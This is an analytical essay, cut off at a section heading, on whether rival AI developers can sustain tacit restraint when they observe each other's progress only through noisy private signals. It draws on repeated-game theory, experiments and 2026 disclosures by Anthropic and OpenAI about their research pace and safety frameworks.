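A company that sells shares to the public can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so rivals have more reason to believe its securities filings than its publicity. Anthropic's filings in autumn 2026 contained an unusually direct statement about its speed. On 10 November, the company said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It can meet this threshold by making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in two, with AI plausibly responsible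 for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The wording matters because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But the filing does not name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

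Rivals could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was speeding up or about to, but not that it had abandoned restraint, because a developer might reach such a threshold and then deliberately slow down. Anthropic's plans for this stage include ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and detailed records of critical development work. Those measures could make fast development safer, but they don't limit its speed.

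Zinner also compared successive versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. Much of its evidence comes from what it calls lagging indicators, such as test scores for finished models, which reflect research done some time before. The time rivals take to detect an acceleration therefore includes the time the developer takes to recognise it, and a developer could breach a tacit understanding without knowing it.

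In the August risk report, Anthropic judged that its pace had not yet doubled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If Anthropic had crossed it by then, almost four months passed before the public announcement.

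METR also had to leave out some of what it learned, because Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models and other material to protect information that could speed up other developers. This precaution is reasonable in a race, but it also withholds evidence that rivals would need to judge whether a race is under way.

Statements of intent in the filings are less informative. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will pace development only if the rest of the industry does too. He describes the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic says it must achieve to avoid losing to its rivals. These statements are probably about as likely from a developer that intends to race as from one practising tacit restraint. A suspicious competitor could read them as an announcement that Anthropic intends to race, but a restrained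 developer would also say that it will hold back only if others do, and both kinds of developer have to warn investors about competition.

Employees can see things that never appear in accounts or satellite images, such as what an internal model is used for and how soon its successor will be ready. In September 2026, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". This comes close to the definition of racing, although he may have meant the whole industry. The anonymous employees who spoke to Mills gave a similar warning but no details that a rival could check.

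Staff may be more willing to speak out when their employer is racing, which would make their disclosures better evidence of racing than a chip purchase. They may also speak out because a newly capable model has frightened them, even if its developer is being careful. A rival would learn most from specific facts, such as when a training run began or how many researchers an internal model has replaced, but confidentiality agreements are most likely to cover these facts.

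The table compares the signals. The delays are approximate, and the last column concerns what a rival could infer from each signal by itself.

| Signal | What it measures | How late it arrives | Who sees it | Does it separate racing from restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and spending | Computing a developer could use | Usually months | Everyone, with better data for paying customers | No, mainly capacity |
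| Data centres and power | Size of a site and its likely computing power | Often before the site opens | Anyone who looks | No, capacity only |
| Releases | Minimum capability | Weeks to months after training | Everyone | Weakly, if there is a large jump |
| Published results | Minimum capability in one field | When the developer chooses | Everyone | Weakly, if far ahead of forecasts |
| Accidents | Some abilities, and that a model is in use | Unpredictable | Often the developer or victim first | Weakly, because carelessness also causes them |
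| Securities filings | Spending and the developer's view of its pace | Weeks to months | Everyone, apart from redactions | Partly, if they describe speed |
| Staff disclosures | Internal use and pace of work | Unpredictable | Everyone if published, otherwise a few people | Potentially well, but hard to check |

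## When each developer holds different evidence

Some of the best evidence about a rival reaches only one developer, through the rival's former staff, a supplier or an in-house analyst's estimate. With such private monitoring, a developer also doesn't know what its rival has learned about it.

When evidence is private as well as noisy, developer A has to judge both what developer B did and what B believes about A. After a public alarm, A knows that B will race, so A does best to race too, even if A is sure the alarm is false. After a private report, A can't be sure what B will do, because B's next move depends on B's evidence about A, which A can't see.

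### How a simple trigger unravels

Suppose that after every round, each developer gets a private report on whether the other held back (a good report) or raced (a bad one). Each report is right 90 per cent of the time, and the two developers' errors are independent. As before, neither can yet see the damage a rival does by racing alone. Both plan to use a grim trigger, which the first bad report sets off.

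After round one, A gets a report suggesting that B raced. A had expected B to hold back, because that was B's plan. If A was certain that B would follow the plan, it should conclude that the report is wrong. Even if A had thought there was a 1 per cent chance that B would race, the report should raise that estimate to only about 8 per cent.

A held back in round one, so there is a 90 per cent chance that B got a good report and will hold back again. At a discount factor of 0.9, racing from round two onwards is worth about 14.0 to A. Holding back for one more round before racing is worth 14.9, because it probably keeps B cooperative for longer. A therefore prefers to ignore the report.

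B can work out that if A will ignore a bad report after round one, B can race in round one without being punished. The same is true for A, so the threat of punishment deters neither developer.

A's report contains no information about what B has seen. A therefore has the same expectations about B after a bad report as after a good one, so A's best choice is the same in both cases.

The threat is credible in later rounds only if developers would act on a bad report after round one. Suppose they would, and A gets a good report after round one and a bad one after round two. B might really have raced in round two, because it had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly receiving a bad report about A after round one. A's bad report is then as likely to be true as false, and A has good reason to race. If neither developer acts on reports after round one, however, both are sure to hold back in round two,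 and A has as much reason to ignore a bad report then as it did after round one. The same reasoning applies to each later round, so the trigger fails in all of them.

Matsushima proved a general version of this result in 1991, as Sekiguchi (2000) describes in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*. If the players' signals are independent and no player randomises, the only equilibria are generally those in which the players act in every round as they would if it were the only round. A and B would therefore race from the start.

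### Starting with some doubt

Sekiguchi found the first way around this problem in 1997. Before the first round, each player chooses at random between following a grim trigger and racing from the start. A bad first report is then worth acting on, because the other player may actually be racing.

For example, suppose reports are right 99 per cent of the time and the discount factor is 0.52. If each developer has about an 8 per cent chance of racing from the start, the other does equally well under either plan and so is willing to randomise. After a bad first report, A believes there is a 90 per cent chance that B will race in the next round, so it is willing to punish. After a good one, it puts the chance at 1 per cent, so it is willing to hold back. Each developer gets an average of about 2.8 a round, compared with 3 from unbroken restraint.

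This solution requires errors to be much rarer than genuine racing at the start. It also works badly for patient developers, who have so much to lose by ending restraint unnecessarily that they will ignore a bad report unless they were already very suspicious. At a discount factor of 0.9, each developer would have to race from the start 93 per cent of the time.

The remedy is to divide the game into interleaved threads, as Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers did for delayed information. With six threads, each made up of every sixth round, the discount factor within a thread is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 0.53, and a small amount of initial racing is enough. But a developer that gets a bad report in round one must wait until round seven to act on it, which is a year and a half if a round lasts three months.

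Obara (1999) extended the method to larger groups with almost perfect private information. Sekiguchi applied it to a ring of traders, each of whom sees only the quality of the goods supplied by the next. Each trader learns of cheating from its neighbour's behaviour, so a trader that cheats is punished only after the news has passed all the way round the ring. With four traders and A and B's payoffs, the discount factor has to be above 0.79 instead of 0.5. Developers could face a similar delay if each had good sources inside only one rival.

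### Shared or conclusive evidence

The trigger failed because A could infer nothing about B's report from its own bad one. If A and B nearly always received the same report, A would infer from a bad one that B had almost certainly received it too and was about to race. A would then race as well, even if it thought the report was wrong.

Mailath and Morris (1999), in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, found that a grim trigger often fails even when players' signals differ only slightly. Under a grim trigger, a single bad report affects behaviour for ever. If only one developer receives it, the two can remain uncoordinated long afterwards without either knowing why.

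Strategies with short memories avoid this problem. In a later paper, *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (2006), Mailath and Morris show that players can always coordinate if their behaviour depends only on a fixed number of recent signals. If A and B look only at the last two reports, for example, a disagreement stops mattering after two rounds. But nearly identical signals are not enough to make every efficient outcome possible. Their folk theorem also requires the signals to be almost perfectly accurate.

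Two developers have almost public information when they read the same independent test results and interpret them in nearly the same way. Rumours and former employees' accounts don't qualify, because the people who know developer A's secrets are usually not the people who know developer B's.

The solution is simpler when only cheating could have produced the evidence. In Kosenok (2005), *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, two firms restrict their output, and each sees a private price that can differ from the expected price by only a limited amount. A price outside that range proves the other firm has overproduced. The firm that sees it then overproduces too, which gives its rival the same kind of proof, and both stop restricting output. If the price noise is small enough, this modified grim trigger works at the same discount factors as if the firms could see each other's output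 exactly.

An AI developer might have similarly conclusive evidence if it obtained the dated records of a training run that a rival would not have started if it were holding back. But most of what developers hear about each other could also be true of a rival that was holding back, or at least be rumoured about one.

### Strategies that leave a rival indifferent

In the strategies Ely and Välimäki found, each player randomises so that the other does equally well by cooperating or defecting, whatever either has seen. Neither player needs to guess what evidence the other has, because guessing differently would not change its best choice.

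For A and B, with reports that are right 90 per cent of the time and a discount factor of 0.9, one such strategy starts with both holding back in round one. A developer that holds back and then gets a bad report races in the next round with a probability of 17 per cent. A developer that races and then gets a good report returns to holding back with a probability of about 9 per cent. Otherwise, each developer repeats its last action.

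If B is holding back, A gains 2 by racing for a round, but racing also makes a bad report more likely, and the added risk of punishment exactly cancels the gain. Each developer averages 2.75 a round. That is also the best symmetric payoff with an equally accurate public alarm, so keeping the evidence private doesn't lower their payoffs in this example.

Each developer has to respond to a bad report by racing with the right probability. If A's discount factor is 0.95, the right probability for B is 8 per cent. If B thinks the discount factor is 0.9 and races 17 per cent of the time, A strictly prefers to hold back and no longer wants to carry out its own punishments. If B overestimates the discount factor and races too rarely, A strictly prefers to race. B therefore needs accurate estimates of A's patience, A's payoffs and the quality of B's own intelligence. Even with accurate estimates,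 A is only indifferent about punishing, so it has no positive reason to do so.

Ely and Välimäki's original result covered the prisoner's dilemma with almost perfect information. Hörner and Olszewski later proved a folk theorem for other games, also with almost perfect information, in which players signal what they have seen through their moves.

### Judging a longer record

Players with poor information can wait for more. *Repeated Games with Correlated Private Monitoring and Secret Price Cuts* (Matsushima, 2002) divides the game into long review phases, in which each player counts how often a particular kind of bad signal occurs. If the count passes a threshold, the player becomes likely to punish in the next phase.

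Suppose a bad report arrives 10 per cent of the time if a rival is holding back and 20 per cent of the time if it is racing. A single report is weak evidence, but over 100 rounds a restrained rival would produce about ten bad reports and a racing one about twenty. A developer that took fifteen or more bad reports as a sign of racing would misjudge a restrained rival about 7 per cent of the time and correctly identify a racing one about 92 per cent of the time. With only ten rounds and a threshold of two or more, it would misjudge a restrained rival 26 per cent of the time and identify a racing one 62 per cent of the time.

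The review works only if the rival can't tell how it is going, because a developer that knew it had already failed the review would have no reason to hold back for the rest of the phase. Matsushima therefore had to deal with shared shocks. A recession, for example, affects both firms' sales, so each firm's own sales reveal something about the other's count. He shows that if players can distinguish enough different signals, they can almost always find a kind of bad event that the shock doesn't make more or less likely.

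Matsushima's result holds even when each individual signal is barely accurate, as long as the discount factor is close to 1. He concludes, contrary to Stigler, that two firms can sustain full collusion without communicating, even when they can cut prices secretly.

Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2011) shows that if each player can receive enough different signals, the folk theorem holds for almost all information structures and any number of players. The players don't need to talk to each other or use a public lottery, but they must be extremely patient. The proof relies on players communicating through their actions. For AI developers, that could mean racing for a while to tell a rival something, and the rival might easily misunderstand.

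### Paying for an exact answer

Developers can also look for better evidence. In Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, each player can give up some of their payoff at the end of a round to see exactly what the others did. Nobody else can tell that the player has looked.

Under a grim trigger, neither developer would spend resources on checking what the other has done. If A is sure that B is holding back, A learns nothing by checking, and if nobody checks, B can race. Neither would check under a strategy like Ely and Välimäki's either, because A does equally well whatever B has done. Checking is worthwhile only if the developers are unpredictable at certain times and what each did at those times affects what is best for the other.

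Miyagawa and colleagues construct equilibria with these properties and prove a folk theorem for any finite cost of observation. Players who are patient enough need to look only occasionally. For example, if each look costs 20, looking once every 50 rounds costs an average of 0.4 a round. A higher cost increases the patience required but doesn't rule out cooperation.

This would be encouraging if AI developers could buy exact information. A well-placed source might reveal that a model exists and what staff use it for, but may be unable to say whether the company has sped up. The company itself may not know, as Anthropic's warning to investors showed, and in that case a rival can't buy the answer.

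### Is secrecy or impatience the obstacle?

These results can be taken to show that secrecy does not rule out tacit restraint, since sufficiently patient players can sustain it even with poor private information. They can also be taken to show that the strategies are too demanding to matter, because they may require great patience, many rounds and precisely chosen probabilities, while an AI race could be over after a few rounds. Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues are similarly sceptical in *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors*, where they say the earlier literature shows that cooperation is sustainable only in ideal situations.

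Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, make it possible to test both conclusions. They prove that in any equilibrium, with public or private signals, a player's average gain from a deviation can be no larger than

√[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the signal probabilities. For a report that is bad with probability p under restraint and q under racing, detectability is (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)]. Payoff variance matters because a threat works only if a player's payoff can change.

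The limit holds even if a neutral mediator collects everyone's signals and privately tells each player what to do. Suppose such a mediator always has A and B do the same thing, and they hold back for a share x of the time. A's average gain from racing throughout is 2x, the average detectability is x times that of a single report, and the payoff variance is 4x(1 − x). Substituting these into the formula shows that A and B must race for a share of the time equal to at least

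(1 − δ)/(δ × detectability of one report).

The table applies this to a race with an effective annual discount factor of 0.45, the figure used earlier for developers that see an even chance of someone winning outright within a year. It assumes that a bad report arrives 10 per cent of the time even when a rival is holding back. Each entry is the smallest share of time that A and B would have to spend racing, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily.

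| Chance of a bad report if the rival races | Monthly rounds | Quarterly rounds | Yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 62 per cent | No restraint possible | No restraint possible |
| 50 per cent | 4 per cent | 12 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1 per cent | 3 per cent | 17 per cent |

Restraint can therefore survive a short race if good evidence arrives every month. If the evidence is weak, even monthly reports leave little room for restraint. The chip purchase considered earlier is weaker still, and new, independent evidence of that quality could not support this kind of restraint even if it arrived every month.

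Sugaya and Wolitzky draw the same general lesson, that patience should be measured against the rate at which evidence arrives rather than calendar time. Privacy does not in itself make cooperation impossible, as the optimistic conclusion holds. But that conclusion depends on letting patience increase without limit, and developers that expect the race to end soon can't wait for a hundred weak reports.

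The table also favours restraint by assuming a mediator who can combine the reports and coordinate A and B. Without one, A and B would have to find strategies that achieve the same coordination separately, and the formula doesn't show that they could. Farrell's objection is even stronger here than against a simple trigger, because two developers might independently adopt "race if the other races" but are unlikely to settle independently on a 17 per cent chance of racing after a bad report.

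### What communication adds

Developers could avoid some of these difficulties by telling each other what they have seen. Sugaya's theorem implies that they may not need to if they are patient enough, but at a given level of patience, communication can make a large difference.

*On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2014) shows this in Stigler's setting, where neither of two firms can easily detect the other's secret price cut from its own sales. But the two firms' sales tend to rise and fall together when their prices are similar, and become less closely related if one secretly cuts its price.

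Neither firm can see this change on its own. But the firms can exchange sales figures after every round and stop colluding when the figures differ too much. A firm that has kept its price high does best by reporting honestly, because its own sales are a good guide to its rival's. A firm that has cut its price can lie, but it no longer knows which figure will match its rival's report. Exchanging reports therefore helps expose cheating even though nobody can verify them.

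Awaya and Krishna identify conditions under which, for a fixed discount factor, the firms earn more with such reports than in any equilibrium without them. They point to real cartels, including sugar refiners that met weekly and graphite electrode producers that exchanged sales figures. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) extends the result to other games and any number of players.

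A related paper, *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), gives an example in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Each player receives private signals at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time if both cooperate, 0.205 if one defects and 0.21 if both defect. These rates are so similar that, without communication, the only equilibrium is permanent defection.

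The players' signals disagree at a rate of 0.01 if both cooperate, but 0.1 if either defects. Each private signal is nearly useless alone, but by comparing them the players in effect get one good public signal, with a likelihood ratio of 10. If they can change their actions quickly enough, each can get a payoff of about 0.89, which matches the earlier formula for a public alarm, 1 − 1/(10 − 1).

The example depends on signals that match more often under cooperation. Awaya and Krishna show that communication does not help when the signals match more often under defection. It is unclear which pattern, if either, fits AI developers. Rumours about A and rumours about B come from different people, so there is no obvious reason for them to match when both developers are holding back.

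Developers may still benefit from sharing evidence if there are at least three of them, because two can compare what they know about the third. Folk theorems by Compte and by Kandori and Matsushima use communication between players, under conditions that Awaya and Krishna say only groups of three or more can meet. But economists would not call collusion tacit if it relied on such communication. Competition law makes a similar distinction. Evidence of explicit collusion can lead to fines or prison, but the US Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion was not in itself unlawful.

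### Private signals in the laboratory

People cooperate more when their signals are private than the theory might suggest. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2015), Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette had 206 people at New York University play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs. After each round, a pair had a 90 per cent chance of playing another, so a match lasted ten rounds on average. Everyone then changed partners for a new match, and each session had at least nine matches.

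Players averaged 42.2 points a round when both cooperated and 19.8 when both defected. A lone defector averaged 50.2 points and the partner 11.8. Players in one group saw their partners' choices exactly. In the other two groups, they received signals about those choices that were wrong 10 per cent of the time. Both players saw both signals in the public monitoring group, while each saw only the signal about the other in the private monitoring group.

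The table shows results from the last four matches, when players had the most experience, except for the final row, which comes from an estimate of the strategies players used. A lenient strategy doesn't always punish after a single bad signal.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players made the same choice | 72% | 71% | 66% |
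| Lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Cooperation was no lower with private signals than with perfect information. It was highest with public signals, although the difference from private signals over all rounds was not statistically significant. Players with private signals made matching choices more often than if they had chosen independently.

Players in the private group responded to bad signals, although the unravelling argument predicts that they would ignore them. After cooperating and receiving a good signal, they cooperated again 92 per cent of the time. After a bad signal, the rate fell to 47 per cent. Players also responded more strongly to signals when information was perfect, whereas the simplest version of Ely and Välimäki's strategy predicts a weaker response.

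Many players used simpler rules. The most common strategy in the private group was to always defect, which an estimated 27 per cent of players did. About 20 per cent kept a running count of good and bad signals and cooperated unless the bad ones outnumbered the good. Another 10 per cent defected for ever, but only after three bad signals in a row. In the published version, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the damage from noise.

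This result is much better than in Feinberg and Snyder's experiment, where cooperation collapsed once players could not distinguish cheating from bad luck. Conditions in New York were more favourable because defecting against a cooperative partner gained only 8 points, about a third of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The gain was half the corresponding difference in Feinberg and Snyder's game, and it equals the full difference for A and B. Cooperation may also be harder with more than two players. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which people in groups of 6 or 14 changed partners every round and could not sustain cooperation, even though it was theoretically possible.

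The players in New York also had far more chances to learn than AI developers will have. After every match, they saw all of their partner's choices and signals, including every false alarm, and then started a new one with a different partner. A developer that wrongly punishes a rival may never find out that its information was false, and it can't restart the race to try a more lenient strategy.

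## How hidden capability changes the force of punishment

In the game between A and B, B punishes A by racing too. Real developers have several ways to retaliate, and all of them may do less damage to a rival that has already built a lead in secret.

### How developers could retaliate

The most obvious response to a secret race is to resume racing, but this is slow because a developer that has been pacing must first train a stronger model. The training time adds to the detection lag. If B discovers A's secret race after six months and needs another six to build a competitive model, A has a year of undisturbed gains. With the original payoffs, this raises the annual discount factor needed for restraint from 0.25 to 0.5.

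Releasing a finished model early works faster, because it can start taking the rival's customers at once. But *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, points out that other developers can use a public model to automate their own research or can distil it, which means training their models on its outputs. This helps the rival little if its hidden model is already better. Anthropic has also begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, which would make them less useful to a rival.

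A developer could also punish a rival by relaxing its own safeguards to save time and computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, now mandatory for its most capable training runs, adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing they need. Dropping it would free about a sixth of the total. The rival would face a slightly faster competitor, but the punisher and the rival would both face a greater risk of disaster.

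States have a further option, which is to sabotage a rival's project.

### Published clauses about rivals

Section 4.3 of the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, describes when the company might relax its safeguards. If a rival were to "develop or release" a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It would first have to confirm rigorously what had happened. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

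OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, gave a shorter version of the clause that mentioned only a rival that "releases" such a system. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this version. An internal model could never trigger a clause limited to releases, so a developer could avoid triggering it by not releasing its best models. The framework's full text also covers a rival's unreleased models, including those whose main danger is speeding up AI research, because AI self-improvement is one of its tracked categories.

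Proof is difficult because OpenAI would have to confirm what the unreleased model could do and how well its developer had protected it, and outsiders rarely know either. When OpenAI assesses the risk that already exists from other developers, the framework directs it to consider their deployments and public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI's own commitment to publish test results covers major deployments. If every developer adopted this policy, each could in principle respond to its rivals' internal models, but none would have to publish enough about its own models for the others to respond.

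A demanding standard of proof works like the strict alarm discussed earlier, so restraint requires more patience. The clause also differs from a trigger strategy because it depends on missing safeguards rather than speed, so a developer could race with excellent safeguards and never set it off. But requiring OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly is useful, because a rival that knows why OpenAI changed course is less likely to mistake the response for an unprovoked deviation.

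OpenAI probably did not intend the clause as a threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that fixed risk standards could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The alternative is to consider only marginal risk, the risk that a developer's model adds to what is already there. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that the nuclear and transport industries already use marginal risk, but that measuring it relative to competitors is unusual.

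Most published commitments to stop depend on a developer's own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as of December 2025. Eight, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, set conditions for halting development, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Generally, the developer must stop if a dangerous capability emerges before adequate protections are in place. Taken literally, these commitments are closer to unconditional caution than to tacit restraint. Mowshowitz says Anthropic will pace development only if the rest of the industry does. If he is right, Anthropic's position has since become more conditional, and the company would need to know what the rest of the industry was doing to apply it.

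OpenAI's clause may not last either. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Constantin, OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Until OpenAI settles its rules, rivals will find it hard to predict how it would respond to a deviation.

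### When punishment arrives too late

The argument that hidden capability weakens punishment has three premises: punishment deters a developer only if it can still hurt the developer when it comes, a lead built in secret may last even after it is discovered, and internal models may speed up the research that extends the lead. If all three are true, a developer has less to fear from being caught.

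It is not enough for A's payoff to fall when B retaliates. A has to end up worse off than if it had held back, as it does in the original game. But suppose A keeps a payoff of 1 + k in every round after discovery, where k is the value of its lead. With a lag of one round, holding back is at least as good for A when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ(1 + k)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − (4 − k)δ, so restraint requires

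δ ≥ 2/(4 − k).

With no lead, the threshold stays at its original 1/2. It rises to 0.67 when k is 1 and 0.8 when k is 1.5. When k reaches 2, restraint fails however patient A is, because A gets 3 a round even while B punishes it.

A longer secret race should also produce a larger lead. Suppose a round is a month and each month of secret racing adds 0.25 to k. If B takes L months to react, the condition is δ^L ≥ 2/(4 − k). The table converts the results into annual discount factors.

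| Months before B reacts | Value of the lead (k) | Annual discount factor needed | The same with no lasting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 2 | None is high enough | 0.35 |

If the lead disappears on discovery, enough patience can make up for any delay. If the lead lasts, B has to react before a deadline, which in this example is less than eight months away. After that, no threat to race will work. The figure of 0.25 a month is invented, but Fudenberg and Koh found a similar limit in their model, where the lead is also permanent.

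Real followers may be able to close the gap by hiring the leader's staff, copying its published methods, or distilling its models once these are public. Secrecy blocks some of these routes, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. If a developer keeps its best model internal, its rivals therefore discover its lead later and find it harder to catch up.

What happens to the lead after discovery can matter more than its initial size. Suppose its value is multiplied by m in each later round, so that m is below 1 if the lead fades and above 1 if it grows. With a one-round lag, restraint requires

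4δ − 2 ≥ δk(1 − δ)/(1 − δm).

If the lead fades by 10 per cent a round, restraint is possible at discount factors of 0.79 or more, even when k starts at 2. A patient developer gives most weight to the rounds after its lead has gone, so the threat of punishment can deter it again.

If the lead grows by 5 per cent a round, patience can undermine restraint. When k starts at only 0.5, restraint works for discount factors between about 0.58 and 0.94 but fails above that range, because a very patient developer cares most about distant rounds, when its lead will be largest. No real lead could grow at that rate for ever, but the most patient developers would still race if the lead eventually raised their payoff above 3 and kept it there.

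### How much internal models speed up research

Whether a lead fades or grows depends partly on how much internal models help with AI research. The best public figures on this come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human help.

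| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

A developer whose unreleased internal models were seven months ahead of a rival's could use them to extend its lead. For a rough estimate, suppose the developer has agents as good as OpenAI's in October, while the rival has agents only as good as those from March. If the tasks agents complete take up none of the researchers' time, the developer's staff have to do 54 per cent of the shorter tasks themselves and the rival's staff have to do 77 per cent. The developer would get through the shorter tasks about 1.4 times as fast. For the longer tasks, the ratio is about 1.3.

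Research as a whole would probably speed up less than this, because researchers have to check what agents produce and wait for experiments, which need chips. If the shorter tasks made up only half the time a project takes and the rest stayed the same, the advantage would fall from about 43 per cent to 15 per cent. From August to mid-October, the agents' estimated success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

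OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase since March does not reflect only improvements in the agents. The figures would overstate the improvement if researchers had learned to delegate the easier tasks, and understate it if they had started delegating harder ones. The figures also exclude the help that agents give with tasks they can't finish alone.

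Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep their agents. But rivals have agents too, so a developer's lead grows only if its agents are better than theirs. OpenAI's figures describe a single developer and don't allow that comparison.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the third premise. Internal models can probably help a developer extend a lead of several months, but OpenAI's figures don't show that the lead would keep growing once a rival was racing with good models of its own. METR's calculation that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled is consistent with this, but it also covers only one company.

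Faster research weakens punishment even if the lead stops growing once the secret racing is discovered, because each month of secrecy is worth more. If a month of secret racing added 0.5 to k instead of 0.25, B would have to react in less than four months instead of eight.

### A lead that ends the race

So far, B has been able to punish A forever. But A's secret race might end the rivalry, for example by giving A systems that B could never match. Suppose A has a probability w of winning outright before B can react. A gets v in every later round if it wins and the usual 1 if it doesn't. Its average payoff in later rounds is then 1 + w(v − 1), so w(v − 1) replaces k in the formula. Restraint fails at any level of patience once w(v − 1) reaches 2.

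If victory is worth 5 a round, the threat of punishment no longer deters A once A has at least a 50 per cent chance of winning. If victory is worth 21 a round, a 10 per cent chance is enough, so the threat works only if B is almost certain to catch A in time.

The danger of winning, by contrast, makes restraint easier to sustain. Suppose there is an even chance that A's victory leads to a disaster, after which A gets nothing. The average value of victory falls from 21 to 10.5, and A's chance of winning would have to reach about 21 per cent before restraint failed. A's decision depends on its own estimates of the prize and the danger. If it expects an enormous prize and little danger, a punishment that may arrive after it has won will not deter it.

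### Reserves that rivals don't know about

Hidden models can also help the developer that has to punish. If B has a strong unreleased model, it can release it or use it for research as soon as it discovers A's deviation. In the earlier example, where B needed six months to build a competitive model, this would lower the threshold from 0.5 back to 0.25. It would also reduce the value of A's lead.

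A reserve held by B can also keep B's threat credible. If A's lead lowers B's payoff from racing by more than 1, B does better to give in, so A can race without being punished. A strong reserve makes this less likely.

But A decides whether to race based on what it believes about B. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and A expects a lead worth 2 a round. It values restraint at 30 and racing at 32, so it races. B then brings out a reserve that cuts the value of A's lead to 0.5 a round, and racing turns out to be worth only 18.5 to A. The reserve has made the punishment much worse for A without preventing the race, and B has also lost the benefits of restraint.

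With these numbers, A would have held back even without proof of a reserve, if it had thought there was at least a 15 per cent chance that one existed. Developers have good reason to be this suspicious of each other, since Anthropic has disclosed Model 2 and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published proofs from unreleased models. A general belief that developers keep their best models internal can therefore deter racing to some extent, and it protects developers that have no reserve just as well as those that do.

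A developer with a strong unreleased model in reserve might want to reveal it to deter rivals. But a developer that had been racing in secret would also have such a model. When B shows that it can retaliate, A may conclude that B has already broken the tacit understanding and start punishing B.

A paused project may be safer to reveal. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI had its largest training run on hold. Rivals would have to take OpenAI's word for the pause, but if they believed it, they would learn that OpenAI had slowed down and could speed up again by resuming the run.

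A developer with no unreleased model in reserve has a reason to pretend that it has one, so rivals should give little weight to boasts and more to results they can check, such as a proof. Exaggeration can also backfire, because a rival that believes the boast may take it as evidence that the developer is racing. Exaggerating makes the most sense for a developer that fears being left behind by a rival that breaks restraint, and the least sense if its rivals are quick to punish.

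A developer that hides its strength avoids provoking rivals and makes its work harder to copy, but it gives up deterrence.

OpenAI has recently moved towards revealing more. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, the company published the trend in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help establish a common measure of progress. Rivals could use this trend to judge OpenAI's pace as well as its strength, although OpenAI decides which models to include. The company also says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt its competitive position. This gives OpenAI a reason to want rivals to know about the pause, since the pause sets it back either way but it gains from restraint only if they respond in kind.

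### Sabotage between states

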